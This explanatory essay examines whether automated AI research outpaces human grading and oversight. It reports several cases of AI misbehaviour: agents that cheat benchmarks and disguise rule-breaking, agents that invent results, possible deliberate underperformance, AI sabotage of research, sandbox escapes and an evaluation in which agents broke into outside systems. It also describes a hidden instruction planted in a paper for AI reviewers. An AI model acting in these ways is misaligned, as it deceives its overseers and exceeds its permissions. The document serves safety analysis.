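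At that point the number of researchers depends on the supply of chips rather than people. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others point out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to Exame, they estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half if nothing got in the way. They say an intelligence explosion has not begun, but the newest systems are probably getting close to the tipping point.

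The most extreme speeds plausibly require near parity across the whole job. But speed becomes dangerous once safeguards fall behind, which could happen at much lower speeds. AI might need to take over only about half of the work to double the pace of research. METR's estimated doubling of that pace at Anthropic came when, according to Amodei, models still needed people to build their successors.

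Whether doubling the pace of AI progress is dangerous depends as much on institutions as on AI. If a law took two years to pass, AI would have made as much progress by then as it used to make in four. That might be tolerable for some risks and disastrous for others, but the speed of a legislature doesn't suddenly change when AI matches the best researchers.

The type of research that speeds up also matters. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as in making models run faster on existing chips, and less in designing new model architectures. This could produce a spurt that soon ends. If software already uses half of what a chip can do, AI can at most double the software's speed. Experts could check these improvements by measuring them, so progress could become dangerously fast well before AI research reached the limit of expert judgment.

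### AI systems that shape their successors

Anthropic's separate threshold for this danger, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers systems that might pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It depends on access, autonomy and concealment rather than research skill. The threshold also requires that people rely heavily on the system and that the system could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

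People choose how much to rely on an AI system and how much access to give it. A company could cross this threshold without training a new model, by giving more responsibility to an existing one. The danger therefore doesn't begin at a fixed level of research ability. An AI system that does routine work on training data could, in principle, corrupt the data for the next model even if it had no good research ideas.

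Anthropic says that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. An expert can find a flaw hidden by a mediocre programmer if she reads the code carefully. But Exame reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, and people can't read everything carefully if AI systems write much more than they used to. Experts can therefore lose track of the work even when they could easily understand each piece of it. The coincidence argument doesn't cover this possibility because it is about how difficult the work is to judge, not how much of it there is.

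Still, Anthropic's threshold marks where sabotage becomes plausible, not where it becomes likely. A system that is only moderately good at concealing its actions will often reveal them. Companies can also restrict its access, keep projects separate and review the most sensitive code. These measures should work best against weaker systems, so although the danger starts well below parity, it is probably small at first and grows with ability.

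### Dangerous abilities that arrive before parity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI said that people were still directing the company's research.

A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In one assessment, Astra attacked a web browser, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, OpenAI found that the model could combine several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

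A defender of the second premise can reply that hacking is a separate danger with its own threshold. This is partly right, since a model can be a brilliant hacker without doing any AI research. But an AI system that does research needs access to code, chips and often networks, and hacking skill makes that access more dangerous. OpenAI considers both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and it says the model's unauthorised actions are a risk during internal development as well as after release.

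In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident, Astra's possible cyber abilities and rapid progress in its internal research had all made work on safeguards more urgent.

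However, the danger doesn't simply rise with ability. OpenAI later tested whether models would attack the security systems around a very hard task instead of solving it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. Astra, the more capable model, never tried. This is encouraging, though the test measures only inclination.

OpenAI's experts could still judge Astra's hacking, because an attack either gives control of a computer or it doesn't. In this case, a serious danger came before experts lost the ability to grade it. Faster AI progress makes such dangers more pressing, even if it stops far short of an intelligence explosion, because defenders have less time to prepare for the next model's abilities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that AI-enabled pandemics and attacks on critical infrastructure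 could arrive faster than society can adapt.

### Weak and strong recursion

Some people think the danger begins later or depends mainly on who is in control. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI but does not speak for the company on this, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make better versions of it. Metalworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened.

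Ball sees plenty of weak recursion at AI companies but almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people very often did the specifying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a larger role for AI in research doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. Some observers go further and regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to a workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

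If Ball is right, the worst danger begins when people give up control over AI development, which is partly their choice. A company could keep people in charge after AI reached parity, or hand control to a less capable system before then. Parity makes handing over control tempting because people then slow the work down without obviously improving it.

Ball accepts that weak recursion could make AI improve faster than ever over the coming year or so, and significantly raise the risks in cryptography, biomedicine and chemistry. But he argues that these risks don't justify a ban, because the same abilities could produce new medicines and more secure software, and because companies need AI for their safety work.

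Others reply that acceleration is itself dangerous because it leaves less time for safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues add that regulators and democratic procedures might fail to keep up. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, among other measures.

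This reply is strongest where the danger comes from people. If rapid progress turns a company's small lead over its rivals into a decisive one, that company could gain enormous power even if its AI follows instructions exactly. Keeping humans in control would not solve this problem and might contribute to it, depending on who those humans are.

Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion is more useful for the danger of losing control of AI, but the two can be hard to tell apart when research moves very fast. Suppose a company's directors meet every three months to approve its research plans. At ten times the current pace, they would face about two and a half years' worth of progress at each meeting. They would formally be in charge, but they might have time only to approve what the AI systems recommended.

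AI could help people keep up, as Ball hopes, by monitoring other AI systems and speeding up safety research. But if AI first speeds up the work that is easiest to check, safety research may fall behind, because much of it is hard to check. People could therefore lose control without deciding to give it up, by continuing to approve work they can no longer judge.

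## Whether experts can grade research at their own level

The third premise is that human experts can no longer grade AI research once it matches the work of the best human researchers. This seems odd at first, because good researchers routinely grade work at their own level in peer review. A referee doesn't have to be cleverer than the author, since checking a result is usually easier than finding it.

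Still, peer review works rather badly. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true because committees reject most submissions. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and 12 of those are the same, each accepts 13 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 26.

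Experts already grade their peers' work unreliably when they have only a few hours. The premise depends on whether their grading gets worse as AI reaches their level, and that varies with what they are judging.

| Grading task | What the grader has to do | Where experts begin to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a measured result | Rerun the code and compare the numbers | Far above parity, if the measure is sound |
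| Finding an honest error | Notice a bug, a biased sample or a conclusion that doesn't follow | Gradually, with no obvious break at parity |
| Finding a hidden flaw | Notice something the author took trouble to conceal | Possibly below parity, depending on skill at concealment |
| Judging which idea is worth pursuing | Predict what will work before anyone has tried it | Well below parity |
| Keeping up with volume | Read enough of the work to judge it | Below parity |

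None of these tasks seems to break down specifically at parity. But most of the evidence comes from systems below parity, so the table's claims about stronger systems are partly extrapolation.

### Results that experts can measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The newer model far outperforms skilled researchers at this narrow kind of work, yet grading it requires little more than timing the code.

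A score measures only what people designed it to measure. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The experiment measured the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and the score was the share of that gap closed. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000. Anyone with the code could confirm the 97%. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and the score couldn't have shown this. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the experiment relied on their judgment before anything was measured.

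### Honest errors and hidden flaws

Much research has no such score, so Kirgis and colleagues devised what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The authors have spent months on the same question, and the agent can't look up their answer.

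They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about AI models for tables of data and how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for computing, and web access.

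The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they abandoned promising hypotheses after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the project, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

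The graders did well here, finding specific faults and recognizing which were fatal. AI reviewers were worse at telling fatal faults from minor ones. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear rejection. Its reviews listed many of the same faults but mixed them in with numerous minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

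It is less clear what this shows about grading at parity, because neither paper came close to it. A grader who would reject any AI-written paper would have given the same two verdicts. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, they had already answered the question in their own way, and some of them were co-authors of the study. The study's core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults, so the failure is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

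Shadow evaluations should also work only up to about parity with human researchers, and not far beyond it. The graders are so good because they answered the question first, and there are no such graders once AI systems work on questions that no person has answered.

Experts miss honest errors in work well within their abilities. Anthropic checked past failures of its claude.ai service and found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. The company describes the engineers who wrote that code as among the best in the world at building such systems. People missed these bugs even though finding them didn't require superhuman insight. They will also miss errors in AI-written work of any quality, though tools like this reviewer can help them catch more.

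A deliberately hidden flaw is harder to find than an honest error, because the author can put it where reviewers are least likely to look. An AI system could therefore get a flaw past people who are much better researchers than it is.

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that their agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look stronger. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time. This is mildly encouraging, but the search could have missed some concealment. Planting flaws is a better test because the testers know how many there are to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a company would direct an AI system to sabotage its research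 and see whether the normal checks caught it.

### Ideas that nobody has tried yet

Experts are bad at predicting which research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 natural language processing researchers to judge 45 pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers. The researchers weren't shown the results and were asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it.

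The majority of experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching papers. It was right on 29 pairs (64.4%). The most accurate experts on each topic, chosen with hindsight on the same pairs, were together right on 27.

These are small numbers. The model beat the best experts by two pairs, and pure guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. The model's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is better evidence that it can predict anything, but no experts attempted that set. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time.

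Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, and compare this with agreement among conference reviewers. The figure is inflated because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts therefore hardly agreed with each other, which means they didn't share a mistaken theory about what works.

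Experts should do better when they can discuss an idea and run a small trial, as they can at a company, than when they have nine minutes with a summary. Still, the result suggests that they can't reliably predict which ideas will succeed, even when people proposed the ideas. If so, they have little of this ability to lose when AI reaches their level, and they already find out which ideas are good by trying them.

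Models can also learn from those trials. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models to make the same kind of prediction, using outcomes from public leaderboards.

Anthropic has compared people and models on a smaller decision, choosing the next step in an investigation. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 in which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher's or the model's choice was better. This judge rated the model's choice better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's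 best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The researchers were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments where they had gone wrong. Anthropic also tested 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with a 64% rate on the first kind and 20% on the second would win about 42% of the time overall, but nobody knows how common each kind is. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because it compares different models on the same moments.

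The judge had hindsight, and a grader who couldn't have chosen the right step may recognise it easily after seeing what happened. But the session shows only where the researcher's choice led. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to predict how it would have gone. The judge was itself a Claude model, so it may share some of the contestants' blind spots.

### Noticing that a system has reached the line

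The third premise also has a logical problem. To notice that a system has reached a threshold, graders have to be reliable only up to that threshold, not beyond it. A two-metre measuring rod can show that somebody is at least two metres tall, even though it can't show how much taller. Similarly, the authors in a shadow evaluation know what a good answer to their question looks like, so if an agent hands in a paper as good as theirs, they can conclude that it has reached the threshold.

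Suppose research ability has a score, the threshold for automated AI research is 95, experts can grade reliably up to 100, and the current model scores 81.

- If each new model gains 3 points, the next ones score 84, 87, 90, 93, 96, 99 and 102. The graders watch the models approach, and they can still score the first two that cross the line.
- If each new model gains 20 points, the next one scores 101. The graders' last reliable reading was 14 points below the line, and the new model is already beyond them.

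The first reply to the objection is that a model's score can jump from 81 to 101, so graders who are good enough to recognise a system at the line may never see one there. If each model improves on the last by 5 points or fewer, the first model past the line always scores 100 or less, and graders can score it. If each improves by 20, the first model past the line could score anywhere in the 20 points above it, and graders can score only the lowest quarter of that range.

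Even then, the grade for a model at 101 depends on how the graders fail. If they can tell that the work is beyond them, they know that the model has passed 95, though not by how much. If they mistake unfamiliar work for bad work, they may score the model at 85 and clear it. Chan and colleagues foresee less intelligible results and less visible errors, which would push the grade in different directions. Graders who miss errors score a model too high, which brings a false alarm. They would overlook the crossing only if they failed to see the merit in work they can't follow.

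The size of the steps between models also matters more than where the graders' limit lies. Suppose the coincidence argument is right and graders are reliable only up to 95. If each step is 3 points, they could still reliably grade a model at 93, so they would know that the next model would probably cross the threshold. Extending their limit from 95 to 100 hardly helps if each step is 20 points.

The second reply is that a developer needs a margin to rule a model out. If scores can be wrong by 4 points, a model that scores 90 is safely below 95, but one that scores 93 might really be at 97. A developer that also wants to know, before training its next model, whether that model could cross the threshold has to add the size of a step to the margin. With steps of 3 points, it can be confident about the successor of a model at 87, since 87 + 4 + 3 is 94. With steps of 20 points, the current model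 would have to score 70 or less, so a developer with a model at 81 should already be preparing.

This reply is correct, but it gives the premise little support. It moves the point of decision down to 70 or 87, where the work is well within graders' competence. The drawbacks are false alarms and precautions that come early, perhaps by a whole generation of models. A developer also has to guess the size of the next step, and if it expects 3 points and gets 20, the margin will be too small.

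The third reply, that a system may perform below its ability, is harder to answer. If a model that could produce work worth 96 submits work worth 85, even perfect graders will give it 85, and the developer will underestimate the model's ability.

Even without any deceit, models have already appeared less capable than they were. On Wen and colleagues' full test, GPT-4.1 was correct about 52% of the time before training on past examples and 77% afterward. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoner, also did little better than chance without such training. Someone who had tested only these versions would have concluded that language models couldn't do the task.

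The agents in the shadow evaluations may also have performed below their ability. Both spent less than half of their budget for using the model. The software that ran them crashed and restarted 14 times in one project and five in the other, and with each restart the agent lost some of what it had learned. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts explain the poor results, because the two projects failed in similar ways despite the difference in how often they restarted. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

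A model might also hold back on purpose. Wen and colleagues could train the ability out into the open because they had thousands of pairs with known outcomes, and open-ended research offers no comparable stock of answers. (Cheating causes the opposite error, a score above the system's real ability.)

### When there is too much to read

All this assumes that somebody reads the work. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI may produce too much work for humans to oversee long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand.

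Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to review and leaving fewer people to review it. It can also narrow the gap, because researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, and AI systems leave far more complete records of their work than people do.

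Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Programmers propose changes to these projects as pull requests, which others can review and comment on before the project adopts them. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the second quarter of 2026. Reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of reviewed code in early 2024. By June 2026, they left 1.8 where no AI use was detectable and 1.4 where it was.

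The share of pull requests that got any human review changed much less. It stayed at roughly 80% where no AI was detectable. It was typically about 8 points lower where AI was detectable, though that difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of pull requests. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in projects that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so much of the fall came from a changing mix of projects.

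Comments per line is a weak measure of attention, because a reviewer who reads a change twice as long and makes the same number of comments has halved her rate. The study's totals imply that, where no AI was detectable, comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1, while comments per line fell by more than half. The rest of the decline comes from longer pull requests, which grew from an average of about 370 lines to 600. The line counts also include files that no person would read.

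Fewer comments might also mean that the code is cleaner or that automated reviewers now handle the trivial complaints. The study doesn't measure whether more errors got through. It also misses much AI use, since many tools leave no trace, and open-source projects may not resemble AI companies. The data make it plausible that reviewers are giving each review less attention, but don't show that review has failed.

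The companies show signs of the same strain. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. If engineers had spent the same hours on review, each line would have got an eighth of the attention. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

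A review bottleneck is partly good news, because it means that work is waiting to be checked. If a company insists on review, too much volume slows its research. Oversight suffers only if the company responds by approving work without checking it or by leaving the checking to other AI systems. A developer can always solve a volume problem by slowing down, but that wouldn't help with work its experts can't understand however long they have.

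### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining companies' researchers to make the companies keep up with their own research. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and study it in private. They then call in the people responsible, at short notice, for an oral examination of perhaps ninety minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

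For every important aspect of the design, code and process, at least one of them must be able to explain it. They must also know the findings and analysis well. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can. If they fail, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until they have filled the gap, and repeated failures bring heavier penalties.

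Auditors can check only a sample of the work, but this is enough to detect widespread ignorance. If people don't understand a fraction *f* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits all miss the problem is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If they poorly understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they poorly understand a twentieth, the same chance takes 90 audits. This assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, they need 35 audits instead of 17 in the first case.

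No company has tried the proposal. Bodkin and colleagues concede that their grading criteria are immature, and that the few organisations able to do such audits depend on the goodwill of the companies they would be judging. They suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's. A pilot that found no problems could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits didn't detect ignorance.

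The audits also test whether people understand their work, not whether the work is correct. In one of the invented cases that accompany the proposal, an engineer discards an odd result on poor grounds but still passes, because he can explain what he did and sees the weakness when the auditor asks about it. A team could also explain its work fully without knowing that an AI system had hidden a flaw in it. So an audit helps with volume, and perhaps with honest errors, but much less with flaws that an AI system has concealed.

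It would, however, catch research too advanced for anyone on the staff, which ordinary grading might miss. Nobody could explain such research, so the team would fail, and the auditors wouldn't need to decide whether the work was brilliant or wrong. They might not be able to tell whether the team had been careless or the work was beyond human experts, but under the proposal the company would have to stop in either case.

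### Losing the skill to check

Experts' ability to grade also depends on how they learned their trade. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on how AI help affects programmers learning something new. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python library none of them knew, some with an AI assistant and some without. They completed two programming tasks and then took a quiz.

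The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. It averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the group without AI. That gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes it as a 17% reduction. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to find errors in AI-written code.

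This was a short experiment with beginners, and it measured what they failed to learn. It doesn't show that experienced researchers forget what they know when they hand work over to AI, which is what Chan and colleagues fear. Grading may therefore worsen slowly, as today's experts are replaced by people who learned by delegating to AI. If AI systems reach parity within a few years, today's experts will still be grading them.

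How people used the assistant also mattered. According to Anthropic's account of the study, those who handed over the whole task scored lowest, while those who asked for explanations, or asked conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, understood more.

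## Ways to check research beyond expert judgment

The limit of expert judgment applies to experts who work unaided, and researchers rarely do. They time programs, repeat experiments, have computers check proofs and ask AI systems to look for mistakes. These methods let people accept or reject work they couldn't judge by reading it. But every method leaves something for people to judge, and for some kinds of research that is the hardest part.

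### Measuring the outcome

The simplest method is to measure what the research achieved, as Anthropic does when it times code that its models have sped up. To check whether an AI system's new training method lowers a model's loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts), people can train one model with the new method and one with the old, then compare their losses. They can do this without understanding why the method works. Measuring results also lets RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, score submissions automatically.

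Measurement needs a number that tracks what people care about, and some protection against AI systems that raise the number in other ways. Some safety research meets both conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to train bad behaviour out of small, publicly available models. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to go along with harmful requests). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared their scores.

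Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of its gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together before taking a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

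The agents raised the score on all ten failures. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same benchmarks and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. Each researcher submitted an idea without seeing its score, while the agents could look at their results and try again. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 5 points above its true value. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, where none both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.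 Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

Chen and colleagues instead propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. In their experiment, the human contribution that mattered was deciding what to measure, since agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

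The agents sometimes cheated. An AI monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. In most cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but some agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor could have missed others, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

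### Testing on something new

A good score can also be misleading without cheating. When agents in the same study worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. The usual protection is a held-out test, which the researcher never sees. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten.

A held-out test loses some of its value once people use it to choose between methods, because the chosen method may have scored well by chance. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they added another test that played no part in the choice. In this test, an automated auditor called Petri talked with each model and tried to draw out the bad behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

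That is good evidence about small models, but the most important case for automated AI research is an AI system training a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this too. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to guide its search, so this result is less independent than the small-model results.

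If another team replicates an experiment and gets the same answer, luck and careless setup become less likely explanations. The team needs the code, the data, enough chips and often the model, which companies may not share. Replication also can't fix a badly designed test, because every team that runs it will get the same misleading answer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can go further and have a computer check a proof. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes out a statement and every step of its proof, and the computer confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check works the same way even if the proof is a million lines long or its author isn't a person.

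On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that about 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

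Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. The error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit.

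Outside checking has been slow since then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. By late November nobody had checked the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

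Another OpenAI result shows how much faster checking can go with Lean. On 26 October the company announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, and the Lean version to about a million lines. OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists, which checked that the Lean version addressed the right problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They could check the result in about two weeks without fully understanding the proof because they had to understand only the question.

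The formal statement must match the problem people had in mind, or the computer will certify an answer to a different problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

A Lean proof can also differ from the proof in the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The paper's argument may therefore be one that no computer has checked.

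Formalising a proof can also be a large project. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result. AI systems can increasingly do this work. The greater obstacle for AI research is that most of its claims aren't theorems. It is possible to prove that a program always sorts a list correctly, but nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a formal statement.

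Even a perfect check of every proof wouldn't be enough to judge the model's ability. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, published results on 372, and claims full solutions to 63% of those. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of the total, but the success rate could be higher because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants it to publish the failures too. Anyone can rerun a Lean proof, but only OpenAI can test how easily its model found it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland also said that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can run the model.

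### AI reviewers and debate

When people can neither measure nor formalise a piece of work, they can ask an AI system to find its mistakes. This can work even if the system is much better at research than the person using it, because an error is often easier to confirm than to find. For example, if the system flags a wrong sign on page 40, a mathematician can check that sign.

When an AI reviewer gives only a verdict, a person still has to decide what to do with it. After the October release, the mathematician Melissa Lee used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, to check one of the prominent results. Its output described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. The verdict may have been right, but a reviewer that rejects every extraordinary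 claim would have given the same one.

An author can also try to influence an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint containing a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to be "balanced but ultimately good". The research sleuth Nick Brown found it inside a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. A capable AI author might use methods harder to spot, such as arguments that it knows a particular reviewer finds convincing.

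Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is an attempt to make AI reviewers more trustworthy by setting them against each other. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides who won. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The debaters can also narrow the dispute. If a challenger says in each round which half of an argument contains the error, ten rounds reduce an argument of about a thousand steps to a single step, which the judge can examine.

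This works only if the honest side can find the error and the judge gets the last small question right. But an AI system might suspect that a long argument is wrong without being able to locate the flaw, and some research questions don't break down into steps that a judge can check.

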